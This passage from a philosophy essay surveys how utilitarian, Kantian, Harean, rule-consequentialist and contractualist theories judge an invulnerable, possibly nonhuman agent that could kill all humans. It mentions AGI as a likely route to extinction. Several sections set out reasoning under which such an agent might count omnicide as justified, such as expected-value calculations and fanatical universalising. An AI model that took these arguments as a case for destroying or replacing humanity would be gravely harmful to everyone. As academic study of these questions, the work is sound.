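Crisp claims only that this is at least as reasonable as optimism or suspended judgement, not that it is true. To defend line 1, he points out that some people think no number of cold lemonades could equal the value of reading a Jane Austen novel, or that no number of years with a sore hangnail could be as bad as a year of agony. If goods can differ from each other in this way, and bads can too, he sees no reason to rule out such a difference between goods and bads.

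The best-known objection begins with an hour of hangnail pain, which enough pleasure could surely outweigh, and makes the pain very slightly worse at each step until it becomes torture. If no amount of good could outweigh the torture, one of these slight increases must turn an hour that some amount of good could outweigh into one that no amount could. Crisp answers that we can tell a bald man from a hairy one without knowing which hair made the difference. But we can leave the boundary of baldness vague because little depends on it, whereas in the torture series a slight increase in pain would decide whether all the happiness in history is enough to outweigh the hour.

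Another objection is that if the hour of torture were split into 3,600 seconds scattered through an immensely long and happy life, choosing a painless death now instead would seem a clear mistake. Crisp thinks we react this way because we judge each second on its own, when we can grasp how bad dread and despair are only by imagining a stretch of them. This helps explain why the unbroken hour is so terrible, but seconds that lie years apart may contain no stretch of dread or despair.

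Crisp is more persuasive about the limits of our judgement. Most of us have never undergone severe torture, and those who have often say that they cannot convey or even recall how bad it was. Crisp suspects that survivors would accept line 1 more often than the rest of us, though he admits that nobody has tested this. He also concedes that someone could propose a good so great that no suffering could outweigh it. He finds this less plausible, but calls the optimism built on it no less reasonable than his pessimism.

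Declining to deflect an asteroid is also different from killing everyone. Crisp notes that Williams went further and wrote that if we had an adequate idea of the world's suffering and acted on it, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could". Williams meant this as a warning against trying to look at the world so impartially, but Crisp thinks it correctly describes where impartiality leads. He suggests that the most meaningful lives might even be spent building probes to destroy sentient life elsewhere. But he also notes that if pessimism is true and advanced civilisations tend to discover the moral truth, it is odd that none of them has annihilated us yet.

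### Are the two kinds of utilitarianism equally exposed?

Many philosophers have cited the world-exploder as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that this is a mistake because similar arguments are at least as persuasive against the traditional theory. In some cases, only traditional utilitarianism requires killing everyone. Suppose humanity's future contains 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and the future of its replacements would contain 1,000 and 500. A traditional utilitarian should replace humanity, since the balance of happiness over suffering would rise from 60 to 500. A negative utilitarian should refuse, since suffering would rise from 40 to 500.

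Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples include putting down a badly injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill members of the public. Killing people to make room for happier ones has no such precedent. That seems right, but what the world-exploder does resembles neither example. The officer shoots an attacker to save other people, while the world-exploder, supposedly acting for the sake of the victims or their descendants, kills billions who have attacked nobody and want to go on living.

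He argues that in practice it is not obvious which theory is more likely to recommend killing everyone. Following the essayist Brian Tomasik, he considers artificial general intelligence the technology most likely to cause complete extinction, but says it might also fill space with new sentient beings. It would therefore be a poor tool for a negative utilitarian and possibly a good one for a traditional utilitarian. He calls the two possibilities "roughly equally likely" but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

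Knutsson is right that switching from negative to traditional utilitarianism does not produce an exceptionless ban on omnicide. But Smart's case needs fewer special circumstances than replacement does. Apart from the weapon, it describes the world as we know it, in which everyone suffers sometimes. A traditional utilitarian approves of omnicide only if there is a better replacement for humanity, someone with an enormous capacity for pleasure, or a future that would be bad on balance. If a lone destroyer does not plan to replace humanity and human life would have gone well, the traditional utilitarian condemns the act, but the negative utilitarian does not if the weapon is thorough enough.

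Knutsson objects that it is unclear how to count the scenarios in which each theory approves of killing everyone. That is fair, but we can compare the theories on this one case without counting. He also replies, more radically, that positive welfare does not exist. He reports that even major accomplishments have brought him mainly relief, and that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral. If this were true of everyone, the two theories would always agree, since there would be no happiness for the traditional utilitarian to count. Most people would describe their own lives differently, and Knutsson accepts that further argument may be of little use here.

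### Trading the future for the present

Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that extinction is bad only because of any harm to existing people and the loss of the welfare that future people would have had. On this view, a large enough benefit to people now alive could offset both, even without successors or extreme suffering.

His main example is a travelling salesman from another galaxy who offers humanity a pill. It gives everyone alive the highest possible level of flourishing but makes them infertile. Everyone agrees to take it, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. Da Silva compares this with futures in which people refuse the pill and humanity lasts for a few more centuries or for thousands of years.

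Suppose that every generation has the same number of people, that their lives are equally good without the pill, and that a generation lasts 30 years. If humanity would survive another 300 years without the pill, refusing it adds ten generations. To produce as much total welfare, the pill would have to make each present life eleven times as good. It would have to make each life 101 times as good to match 3,000 more years, and more than 33,000 times as good to match a million. If we care about average welfare instead, and don't count past people, any improvement is enough, because there are no later lives to lower the average.

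Larry Temkin had used a similar pill to argue the opposite. He thought it would be terrible to take a pill that gave each of us a wonderful life of 120 years but caused human extinction, even if taking it were better for everyone who ever lived. Da Silva suspects that people would change their minds if the benefit were large enough. That may be true of a modestly longer future, but it is harder to believe when lives have to become 33,000 times better, and Da Silva says that it depends on the highest possible level of flourishing.

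The pill kills nobody and everyone accepts it, but we could turn the example into omnicide by imagining an agent that gives everyone ten years of unimaginable bliss and then kills them painlessly. Da Silva finds it plausible that dying early would not harm people if they had to do so to get a short period worth more to them than all their remaining years. On a utilitarian view, the agent might then do right even if it never asked them. Most agents in the standard case offer their victims nothing, so the argument does not excuse them. But it shows that a consequentialist need not object to ending humanity in every case, and Da Silva suggests that anyone who believes extinction is necessarily bad may need a rule-based ethics.

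Handfield expects people's attachments to conflict with impartial concern, and this could happen even if nobody gained from extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, because the stars will burn out, so the question is when. If the last generation postpones the end, the people who become the last in its place cannot complain that they would otherwise have been better off, because they would not have existed. Attachments therefore favour carrying on however much the new generation suffers. From an impartial standpoint, that suffering matters, and Handfield assumes that it is better for a population not to exist if all its members fall below a sufficiently low level of welfare. The sacrifice he has in mind is to leave no descendants.

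### Values other than welfare

A consequentialist can count more than welfare when judging outcomes. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) discusses three proposals for what else might be lost. Johann Frick thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a wonder of nature is. If he is right, happier successors would not fully make up for the loss of humanity. Samuel Scheffler thinks that our reasons to continue the chain of human generations do not come only from the welfare of future people. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for the long-term future.

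Fanciullo objects that nobody can say in a principled way how large this extra value is. Suppose a future contains 1,000 lives, each either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1). If all are +1, the future is better than extinction, and if all are −1, he presumes that even Frick and Scheffler would call it worse. Suppose the lives then change from +1 to −1 one at a time. With 500 of each, welfare sums to zero, so humanity's extra value should make the future better than extinction. With 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, the sum is −2. If extinction is now better, humanity's extra value is tiny, since changing one life cancelled it. If the future is still better, it must stop being better at some later point, perhaps at 400 and 600, and Fanciullo sees no reason to choose that point over 399 and 601. He considers the reply that some of these futures are neither better than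 extinction, worse than it, nor exactly as good, but there must still be a first one that is definitely worse.

This is a real difficulty, but it seems to arise whenever we weigh two different things. Nobody can say exactly how much privacy a given reduction in crime is worth, but we do not conclude that privacy has no value. The view that only welfare matters has a similar problem in deciding how much pleasure makes a painful life worth living. Fanciullo also sets premature deaths aside, since in his example people may simply stop being born. He therefore does not ask whether humanity's value gives anyone an additional reason not to kill it.

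The size of humanity's special value is a bigger problem for these views than its precision. In the replacement example, that value would have to exceed 39.68 trillion good years for humanity's survival to be the better outcome, and the agent could always raise the figure by creating more successors. Infinite value would outweigh any number of successors, but it would also make it better for humanity to continue however miserable everyone was, which neither Frick nor Scheffler believes.

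### What power leaves standing

Utilitarians often say that killing everyone would never be the best act in real life. The attempt might fail and leave survivors in misery, other people might retaliate, and anyone known to be considering it would lose the trust and cooperation needed to do good. These are strong objections to an ordinary person releasing an engineered virus, but the agent in the standard case cannot fail and needs nobody's help.

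R. M. Hare and others advise utilitarians to train themselves to follow ordinary moral rules in daily life instead of calculating outcomes, because people who do so generally produce better results. (Rule consequentialists go further and make the rules the test of right action.) Knutsson replies that on Hare's view destroying humanity would still be right whenever it had the best outcome. He adds that the best dispositions vary from person to person, and that a president or dictator is just the sort of person who might do more good by being prepared to kill everyone when enough is at stake. If he is right, Hare's advice is least suited to the most powerful agents.

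Knutsson describes one unusual objection that survives, which is that the agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents do elsewhere in a very large universe. If it kills everyone on earth, it should think it more likely that others are also doing things it would disapprove of. Its strength does not protect it against this, because it has no control over distant agents. But the argument depends on a controversial theory of rational choice and on enough of those agents having values that differ from its own.

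Power also does not protect the agent from error about value. The agent may know every fact about pain, pleasure and the beings it could create, and still be wrong about whether a new happy life makes up for a death. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3, while the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them a −8. They may disagree partly about facts, but some of the gap probably comes from weighing the same facts differently, and more power would not resolve that disagreement.

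Doubt of this kind does not automatically favour restraint. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that creating happy beings has no value and 1 per cent sure that it counts in full. Killing everyone would certainly destroy 320 billion good years, but 1 per cent of the 40 trillion good years the new beings would have is 400 billion. If the agent simply maximises expected value, it will go ahead even though it is almost certain that it is doing something terrible. We might well reject that way of handling uncertainty, but then we need another principle for how the agent should act when in doubt.

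A better argument for waiting is that omnicide cannot be undone, while an agent that nobody can stop can always do it later. A weaker destroyer might lose its chance by waiting, but this one would lose only what it could have achieved in the meantime. If its successors would flourish for a billion years, taking another century to think would lose one ten-millionth of that. The argument doesn't work for a utility monster that is right about its own pleasure, or for an agent that does not care whether it is wrong. It is also weaker for a pessimist who accepts Crisp's first premise, because that century would contain many hours of torture, and on this view no later good could outweigh even one of them.

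## Rules tested by asking what if everyone did it

Consequentialists can end up permitting omnicide when one agent's circumstances are unusual enough. A universalisation test is meant to prevent this by judging the principle behind an act instead of the act's results. We ask whether everyone could adopt the principle, and an agent fails the test if it can succeed only when others don't adopt it. Immanuel Kant devised the most famous test of this kind.

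### Kant's two tests

Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on maxims that we can also will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, and a full statement of it includes both the action and its purpose. To test a maxim, we imagine a world in which everyone with that purpose acts in that way. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, stresses that the test is whether we can will such a world without contradiction, which is not a matter of taste.

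Kant thought a maxim could fail in two ways. It contains a contradiction in conception if we cannot conceive of it as a universal law. His example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he will not. If everyone in need did this, nobody would accept such promises, so nobody could make them. A maxim produces a contradiction in the will if we can conceive of it as a universal law but cannot consistently will it. For example, people could all live by the principle of never helping anyone, but any of us may need help to achieve our own ends.

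Philosophers disagree about what a contradiction in conception is. On the logical reading, the act would be impossible if everyone did it, as with the false promise. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose. The borrower wants cash, and his false promise would not get him any if everyone made such promises, because the lie works only when other people are honest.

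Promising is a practice that universal abuse would end. Korsgaard calls killing a natural action because it depends only on the laws of nature, so no amount of killing will make it impossible. She gives the example of parents who, to get enough sleep, kill children who cry more than average at night. A world where all parents did this would be horrible but conceivable. The conception test therefore does not rule out killing on the logical reading. It may do so on the practical reading, but only if universal killing would frustrate the killer's purpose, so the result depends on why the agent kills.

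### Killing for resources

Suppose the maxim is "I will kill all humans in order to have the resources they use."

On the logical reading, the only oddity is that humanity can be destroyed only once, so not everyone who acts on the maxim can succeed. Ted McNair similarly argued that killing to get what one wants could not be a universal law, because two people might need to kill the same victim and could not both do it. Kleingeld (2018) replies in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* that once one of them has killed the victim, the other no longer needs to. Likewise, a second destroyer would find humanity already gone, which is no contradiction.

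The practical reading is more promising. Korsgaard imagines a candidate who murders a rival to get a job. If this were the normal way to get jobs, the next person who wanted his job would murder him, and he would lose it. She argues more generally that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. If everyone killed for land and metal, whoever held them would be the next target.

The commentary *About the Groundwork* objects that Korsgaard's example works only because jobs are conventional, and that killing people for a natural object leads to no contradiction, logical or practical. But an agent that kills for metal and plans to keep it has as much to fear from rivals as one that plans to keep a job. Kleingeld raises a better objection when she doubts that murderers always want secure possession. An agent that wants to burn all the fuel in one afternoon, for example, does not need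 lasting security.

It is even harder to condemn the agent in the standard case with this test, because nobody could take the metal from that agent even if everyone tried. If the agent is not human, a universal practice of killing humans would not target it. We could restate its maxim as "I will kill anyone who stands between me and resources I want", which is probably closer to its real principle, since it does not care that its victims are human. If everyone acted on that maxim, others would have a reason to attack the agent, but they would still fail.

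That leaves the contradiction in the will. Herman (1989), in *Murder and Mayhem*, set out to explain what is wrong with violence on a Kantian view, having noticed that Kant wrote almost nothing about violent acts other than suicide. She considers the maxim of killing whenever that is necessary to get what I want. As Kleingeld reports it, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If I will anything at all, I must will the necessary conditions of my continued agency.
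2. These include other people's treating my existence as a limit on what they may do.
3. If everyone killed for convenience, people would not treat my existence as a limit.
4. So I cannot consistently will that everyone should kill for convenience.

This works well for human beings, any of whom could be murdered in their sleep. An invulnerable agent will deny line 2, because it can carry on whether or not others respect its existence. A Kantian could answer that the agent should think of itself as one member of the world it is choosing, without relying on its special strength. Kant does describe a moral agent as choosing a world in which it would also have a place. But the agent knows that its place would be safe, and the Kantian has to explain why it should ignore this.

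### Does failing the will test leave room for exceptions?

Kant associates contradictions in conception with strict duties, which allow no leeway, and contradictions in the will with duties that allow some. For example, we must help others but may decide whom to help and how much. Herman saw that if killing for convenience produces only a contradiction in the will, then, awkwardly, we may perhaps do it occasionally as long as we don't make a policy of it. A duty with that leeway would be too weak to forbid omnicide, because an agent needs to commit it only once.

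Kleingeld argues that this misunderstands the leeway. Kant's formula permits us to act *only* on maxims that pass both tests. She imagines a medical student who spends a week revising for exams in a remote place and helps nobody. The student is still committed to helping people, and would look after an injured hiker who turned up. Her brother, also revising, is committed to putting himself first. He would ignore the hiker, and would kill her if her knocking bothered him. Kant allows the student to put off helping people for a week because of another duty, but he never allows anyone to act on the brother's principle.

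This is convincing, and it means that a destroyer who fails the will test has no permission to kill everyone even once.

### Killing out of hatred

Now suppose the maxim is "I will kill all humans because I hate them", and the agent hopes to survive.

There is again no logical contradiction, since we can imagine a world where everyone who hates humanity tries to destroy it. There is no practical contradiction either, because the agent wants humans dead and would still get that result if others joined in. Korsgaard admits that killing from revenge or hatred is a hard case for her reading, because the killer wants an immediate result and has nothing to keep secure afterwards. Unlike the murderous candidate, who had to stay alive to hold the job, this agent can achieve its purpose without surviving, so its hope of surviving makes no difference.

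The result changes if a human who hates humanity also aims to survive as the last person on earth. If all eight billion of us acted on that maxim, at most one could succeed, so the act would defeat its own purpose for nearly everyone. This problem arises only for humans, because a nonhuman agent does not aim to be the last human.

The will test condemns the ordinary hater. If everyone killed those they hated, the hater might well be among the victims, and Herman's argument shows why it could not consistently will this. The argument has to rest on the claim that every agent must will its own continued agency, not on the fact that this one enjoys being alive. Otherwise people with different desires would have different duties, which Korsgaard rightly says a Kantian wants to avoid. Still, an agent that wants to survive can hardly object to our assuming that it wills the conditions of its survival.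 An invulnerable hater, however, can make the same reply as the agent that kills for resources.

### Killing everyone, oneself included

The hardest maxim for the tests to rule out is "I will kill all humans, including myself, so that nobody is left." The agent is human and willing to die, and the maxim can pass the tests without the agent having any special strength.

We can again conceive of a world where everyone with this purpose acts on it, and their doing so would not defeat the purpose. If someone else destroys humanity first, the agent dies earlier than planned but still gets what it wanted. The more people share the maxim, the more likely the purpose is to be achieved.

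The will test also fails to forbid the destruction. Herman's argument relies on the agent willing its own continued agency, but this agent wills that its agency end. If it had to destroy humanity alone, it would need to live until it had finished. In the universalised world, though, others would finish the job, so their willingness to kill the agent would not prevent anything it wants.

Kant had a separate argument against suicide. He thought the natural function of self-love is to improve life, so a system of nature in which self-love led people to kill themselves would contradict itself. Korsgaard replies that someone who wants to die need not want self-love to work properly, or care whether it exists. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that kills everyone out of hatred, because that agent is not acting from self-love.

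A Kantian might insist that a rational agent must will its continued agency, no matter what else it wants. Korsgaard suggests that some purposes may be essential to having a will at all, such as being able to pursue one's ends effectively and adopt new ones. If she is right, the agent does contradict itself. But she only sketches the idea and leaves open which purposes are essential. The idea would also seem to imply that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts wrongly. And it would misidentify what is wrong with killing eight billion other people, which is surely not that the killer gives up its own future.

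An agent that kills everyone to end suffering can escape this test in much the same way. *Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* discusses the principle of killing harmful people to make everyone happier. The philosopher Griffiths argues that this principle would defeat itself if everyone followed it, because people would live in fear of being judged harmful. That is a good reply to a murderer who leaves survivors, but it doesn't apply to an agent that kills everyone instantly, because nobody would be left to be afraid.

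Korsgaard explains these gaps by saying that Kant built the formula around people who make exceptions of themselves, like cheats and liars. An agent that would be happy for everyone to act as it does is not making an exception of itself. She thinks another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat persons as ends, deals with such killers easily.

### Hare's fanatic

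R. M. Hare, who advised utilitarians to follow ordinary rules in daily life, also tried to derive moral conclusions from the meaning of "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he relied on two features of moral judgements. They are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is committed to doing it. They are also universalisable, so he must make the same judgement about every case of the same general kind, no matter who occupies which position.

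In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare supposes that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he must accept that C ought to imprison him, which he is unlikely to do. Even if B owed nobody money, he would have to accept that he ought to be imprisoned if he were in A's position.

But someone might accept it. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* gives the example of a sincere Nazi who holds that all Jews should be killed, and that he should be killed too if he turned out to be Jewish. In the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (Hare 1963), Hare considers how to argue with people who override others' interests in pursuit of an ideal. At this stage he concluded that a fanatic who cared enough about his ideal could escape the argument. A nonhuman agent could be fanatical in the same way if it thought humanity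 should die and accepted that it should die too if it were human. A human who kills everyone, including himself, goes further, because he actually is one of the victims.

Hare later tried to close this gap, and *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives the fullest version. Applied to omnicide, the argument is:

1. If I say that I ought to kill all humans, I must prescribe the same for every similar case, including cases where I am one of the victims.
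2. To represent a victim's position fully, I must form a desire about what should happen to me in that position, as strong as the victim's own.
3. Nearly all the victims want very much to live.
4. I must weigh these desires impartially against my own.
5. So I cannot rationally say that I ought to kill all humans unless the desires in favour of it are stronger, taken together, than the desires against it.

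On this view, the fanatic's ideal is one more preference, and it is a kind of egoism for him to give it extra weight because it is his own. A lone fanatic's desire could outweigh his victims' desires to live only if it were billions of times stronger than each of theirs. Hare thought real people were unlikely to have a desire that strong.

Line 2 is doubtful. A man who has given up drinking may remember exactly how badly he once wanted a drink, and be glad that nobody gave him one. He fully represents the desire without endorsing it, even for a case in which he has it again. Hare replies that the word "I" carries an endorsement, so if I suppose that I am Napoleon at Waterloo, I prescribe, other things being equal, that Napoleon should win. But a fanatic can imagine *being* a victim, and how terrible it would be, without supposing anything that commits him to the victim's side. If Hare were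 right, an agent in the standard case, being well informed, would have to take on eight billion desires to live, so it could not sincerely think that it ought to kill everyone unless its own desire was enormously strong.

Line 4 has a different weakness. In *Hare's Error*, Gale accepts Hare's account of moral language but denies that it leads to equal weight for everyone's preferences. Universalisability requires us only to treat like cases alike, so we can give one person's preferences more weight than another's if we do the same in every relevantly similar case. A fanatic could therefore hold that the preferences of any species that ruins its planet count for nothing. This principle mentions no individuals, and he could apply it to his own species. Hare needs a further premise to rule this out, and a fanatic has no reason to grant it.

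Even if the argument succeeded, it would lead to a form of preference utilitarianism, under which the preferences of a trillion destroyers could outweigh those of eight billion people. It also doesn't apply to an agent that never claims to be doing what it ought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare accepted that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements.

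Hare had been a prisoner of the Japanese during the Second World War. In an unpublished paper from 1949–50, he imagines himself as an interpreter trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick prisoners out to work on the railway. He would show the commander what the choice involved, and after that, he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose". In his later theory, Hare tried to say more to a commander who thought he was doing right, but he did not clearly succeed.

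### A code for everyone

Rule consequentialists compare sets of rules by how well people's lives would go if each set were generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early statement of this idea by George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind determines the rule but that our practice must follow the rule itself.

The best-known modern version is Brad Hooker's. According to *Ideal Code, Real World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it holds that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would produce the most expected well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it. The burden of teaching a code also counts against it, so a simpler code may be better than one that is too complicated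 or too demanding to teach.

Such a code would forbid both omnicide and murder because people are safer and happier when nearly everyone has a strong aversion to killing. Suppose a rival code let people kill everyone whenever they judged that this would do more good than harm. Hooker takes the overwhelming majority to be 90 per cent, which is 7.2 billion people today. If only one in a hundred million of them had the means and made the judgement wrongly, there would be 72 people ready to destroy humanity, each able to do it alone.

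On this view, the agent that wants to replace humanity with a trillion happy beings acts wrongly even if its calculations are correct. The reason, which an ordinary utilitarian cannot give, is that the best code for people in general would not let them act on such calculations.

Besides its prohibitions, Hooker's code contains a clause about preventing disaster that overrides the rules against lying, stealing and killing, according to Woollard (2022) in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*. Without this clause, someone might have to let a city burn rather than break a promise.

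An agent that kills for metal or from hatred cannot appeal to this clause, because it is not preventing a disaster. The agent that wants to create a trillion happy beings might say that it would be a disaster if they never existed. That stretches the word, since nobody would suffer this disaster. But Woollard discusses whether the clause is vague, and a vaguer clause leaves more room for such claims. The best case for an exception is a future in which everyone would be tortured continually, and the agent can prevent this only by killing them painlessly.

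A rule consequentialist can say that human extinction is one of the worst disasters, and that people who felt free to cause it would probably misjudge when to do so. This is a strong argument against a code that permits destroying humanity to prevent a terrible future, but it depends on the risk of error. If everyone could identify such a future with certainty, and the exception did not weaken people's aversion to killing in other cases, the code with the exception would probably have better results. So rule consequentialism forbids omnicide in any situation we are likely to face, though not in every conceivable one.

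For everyone else, the clause strongly supports protecting humanity. Hooker thinks that the burden of teaching people to prevent disasters limits how much the clause can demand of them. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that this limit does not apply to reducing risks to humanity's survival. If so, people may have to make large sacrifices to stop a destroyer while they still can.

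### An agent outside the code

An agent in the standard case may never have accepted Hooker's code, but its acts are still wrong if the code forbids them. Hooker assumes that 90 per cent of the population accepts the code, and a murderer in the remaining tenth still does wrong.

A nonhuman agent raises a different problem, because the code might not have been chosen for beings like it. Hooker assumes that new generations will not be genetically altered, and says that the best code would probably be different if they were. He has good reason to think so, because the value of a rule depends on how easily people learn it, how often they misapply it and what they need from one another. An agent that never makes mistakes and needs nothing from anyone differs from us in all these ways.

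If we apply the human code to this agent, its act is wrong, but the argument from human error no longer explains why. We could instead choose one code for humans and destroyers alike. With one destroyer and eight billion humans, the act would still be wrong, because a code that nearly all of them internalised would have to forbid killing humans. If there were a trillion destroyers, they would make up more than 99 per cent of the population, and the best code would be mainly a code for them. It might still forbid killing humans, since a general aversion to killing would be simpler to teach than one with an exception. But if the destroyers could easily learn the exception, and would flourish on the land they took, the best code might let them kill us.

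## Duties owed to each person

Rule consequentialists forbid killing because people in general live better under the rule, so their ban could lapse in a population made up mostly of destroyers. Believers in individual rights instead hold that each of us owes it to every other person not to kill them, and that a killer wrongs the victim however much the killing adds to total well-being. On this view, omnicide would be eight billion separate wrongs, and the pleasure of a trillion destroyers would not make up for any of them.

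### Ends and means

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to set goals and act for reasons, which other species might share. A rational agent that isn't human can therefore violate the formula too.

Kant allowed using other people as means, as we do whenever we take a bus, but he objected to using them in ways they could not agree to. His example is again the man who borrows money on a false promise, since the lender cannot agree to a plan that works only if he doesn't know about it. An agent that harvests people for building material plainly uses them merely as means, but one that kills people because they live on top of the metal it wants is not using them at all, since it would have preferred that nobody lived there.

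To condemn that agent, Kantians need the other half of the formula, which requires us to treat people as ends. We do this only if we let the fact that they have purposes of their own limit what we do to them. This clearly rules out killing people for being in the way when they want to live, though critics often complain that the requirement is too vague to settle difficult cases.

The agent that passed Kant's universalisation tests did so because it was willing to die with everyone else. The formula condemns it too, because its own willingness does not justify killing people who are unwilling. The same objection applies to R. N. Smart's benevolent world-exploder. Some people might accept a painless death if he asked them, but their consent would not cover the rest.

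Robert Nozick's side constraints develop Kant's idea. Suppose I can prevent five murders by committing one. I ought to commit it if my goal is to minimize the number of murders, but a side constraint against murder forbids it, even though five people will die. Nozick argued that there are only individual people with their own lives, and no larger being who bears one person's loss and enjoys another's gain.

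*Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) quotes a similar view from Peter Vallentyne, who thinks we must sometimes respect autonomous beings at the expense of overall value. It also notes that Alastair Norcross denies that the separateness of persons counts against consequentialism. The five murder victims have separate lives too. Defenders of constraints reply that my duty concerns what I do to each person, not how many wrongs happen in the world. This dispute matters little when the agent is killing for metal or from hatred, but much more if the agent believes it is preventing something worse.

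### What each victim could object to

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism bases duties on what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. The parties look for terms that others have no good reason to refuse, rather than bargaining for advantage, so a destroyer gains nothing from being strong.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) describes two limits that Scanlon places on objections to a principle. Impersonal values, such as the beauty of a canyon, are not in themselves grounds for rejecting it. Only individuals' own reasons count, so people cannot combine their objections.

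Suppose a trillion destroyers propose a principle that lets them kill humans for metal. Each human would lose their life under that principle, while each destroyer would lose only some metal if the killing were forbidden. Any one human therefore has a stronger objection than any one destroyer, however many destroyers there are. The happy successors who might replace us do not change this result, at least if Scanlon is right that people who never exist have no complaint.

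The ban on pooling helps less against a single utility monster, which would lose far more welfare by sparing us than any one human would lose by dying. Contractualists need to say that the strength of an objection depends on more than the amount of welfare at stake. Scanlon allows this, and a person plausibly has a stronger objection to being killed for someone else's pleasure than the monster has to missing that pleasure.

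### Finneron-Burns's four reasons

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied contractualism to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considered four reasons for thinking that it would be wrong to cause it:

1. It would prevent a great many people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would make existing people suffer pain or die early.
4. It would cause existing people psychological harm, such as despair or the loss of meaning in their projects.

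Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. The loss of civilisation is impersonal, though someone who has devoted their life to a part of civilisation may have a personal reason to mind. On the people who would never be born, she argues, in a passage Beard and Kaczmarek quote, that we wrong someone only if we fail to take their interests into account. If we follow a principle that lets us not create a person, that person never exists to bear any burden. She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself.

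Omnicide is therefore wrong because of what it does to people now alive. If the agent kills everyone instantly and without warning, only the third reason applies, since nobody is left to despair. A contractualist who accepts this argument will find it hard to agree with Parfit that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent. If everyone is killed, each person in the remaining 1 per cent has the same complaint as the other victims. If only 99 per cent are killed, the survivors may even have a complaint of their own, because they have to live with what happened.

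Beard and Kaczmarek object to excluding merely possible people. They consider but do not adopt the view that never existing is as bad for someone as having a life of neutral value. As Finneron-Burns had objected, nearly everything we do affects who will be born, so on that view someone could reject nearly every principle.

Their own proposal, developed from Parfit's last paper, is that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. Creating someone with a happy life therefore benefits them. Nobody is worse off if we could do this but do not, but we have failed to do something that would have been good for someone. They ask why contractualists should count burdens but ignore missed benefits of this kind. They also point out that these interests belong to people in the outcome where those people exist, so we do not have to imagine complaints from people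 who do not exist.

This is a reasonable challenge to the view that possible people cannot matter to a contractualist. But it is harder to see how possible people's claims could make extinction wrong. Couples may presumably choose to have no children because they would rather not, so that preference must outweigh a possible child's claim. If contractualists consider claims one at a time, each claim is just as weak when there are 100 trillion possible people. To condemn extinction for the sake of possible people, Beard and Kaczmarek would need to let the claims add up, or show that existing people owe posterity something that a particular couple does not. And if claims could add up, the claims of the trillion happy successors could add up too.

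### Extinction without killing

Suppose the agent forcibly sterilises everyone. Nobody dies early, but everyone has a strong objection to an assault on their body. Those who wanted children can no longer have them, and others may despair when they realise there will be no next generation. Samuel Scheffler has argued that people would lose interest in much of what they now do if they knew humanity would end soon after their deaths, even if they lived as long as expected. Forced sterilisation is therefore wrong on contractualist grounds, though killing everyone would be worse.

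Suppose that the agent sterilises everyone secretly and painlessly, with a substance in the air. People would soon notice that no babies were being born, and many would suffer as they would under forced sterilisation. Suppose also that the substance prevents this suffering by keeping everyone cheerful and taking away their wish for children. Nobody would then have grounds for complaint if the only grounds were pain, early death and psychological harm.

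That conclusion is hard to accept, because the agent has denied people a decision about their own bodies and lives and altered their minds so that they would not object. Contractualists can avoid it by adding loss of control to the list. Scanlon thinks people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, and a person can lose that control without feeling any worse. Kantians would object too, since the plan depends on deceiving people and makes their consent impossible.

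Finally, suppose that everyone decides, freely and with full information, not to have children. If nobody suffers as a result, none of the victims' complaints remain, and Finneron-Burns's argument implies that this would not be wrong. Unanimity may not be necessary. Someone who longs for humanity to continue has a real complaint, but unwilling people would have a much stronger complaint against a principle that required them to have children. The last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, which gives people a reason to plan the ending carefully.

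Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, hold that even an extinction everyone agreed to would wrong our ancestors, because it would make their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2022), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that their main argument assumes without support that the benefits of coming into existence are real and important. This looks like a serious gap. A soldier who died to protect his grandchildren did protect them, whether or not they had children. Extinction would make his sacrifice less worthwhile only if part of the good he died for was the existence of later people.

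Even if Kaczmarek and Beard are right that we have an obligation to the dead to keep humanity going, that obligation has limits. The dead did not ask us to go on no matter what, and many of them would not have wanted their descendants to raise children in misery.

### What else is lost

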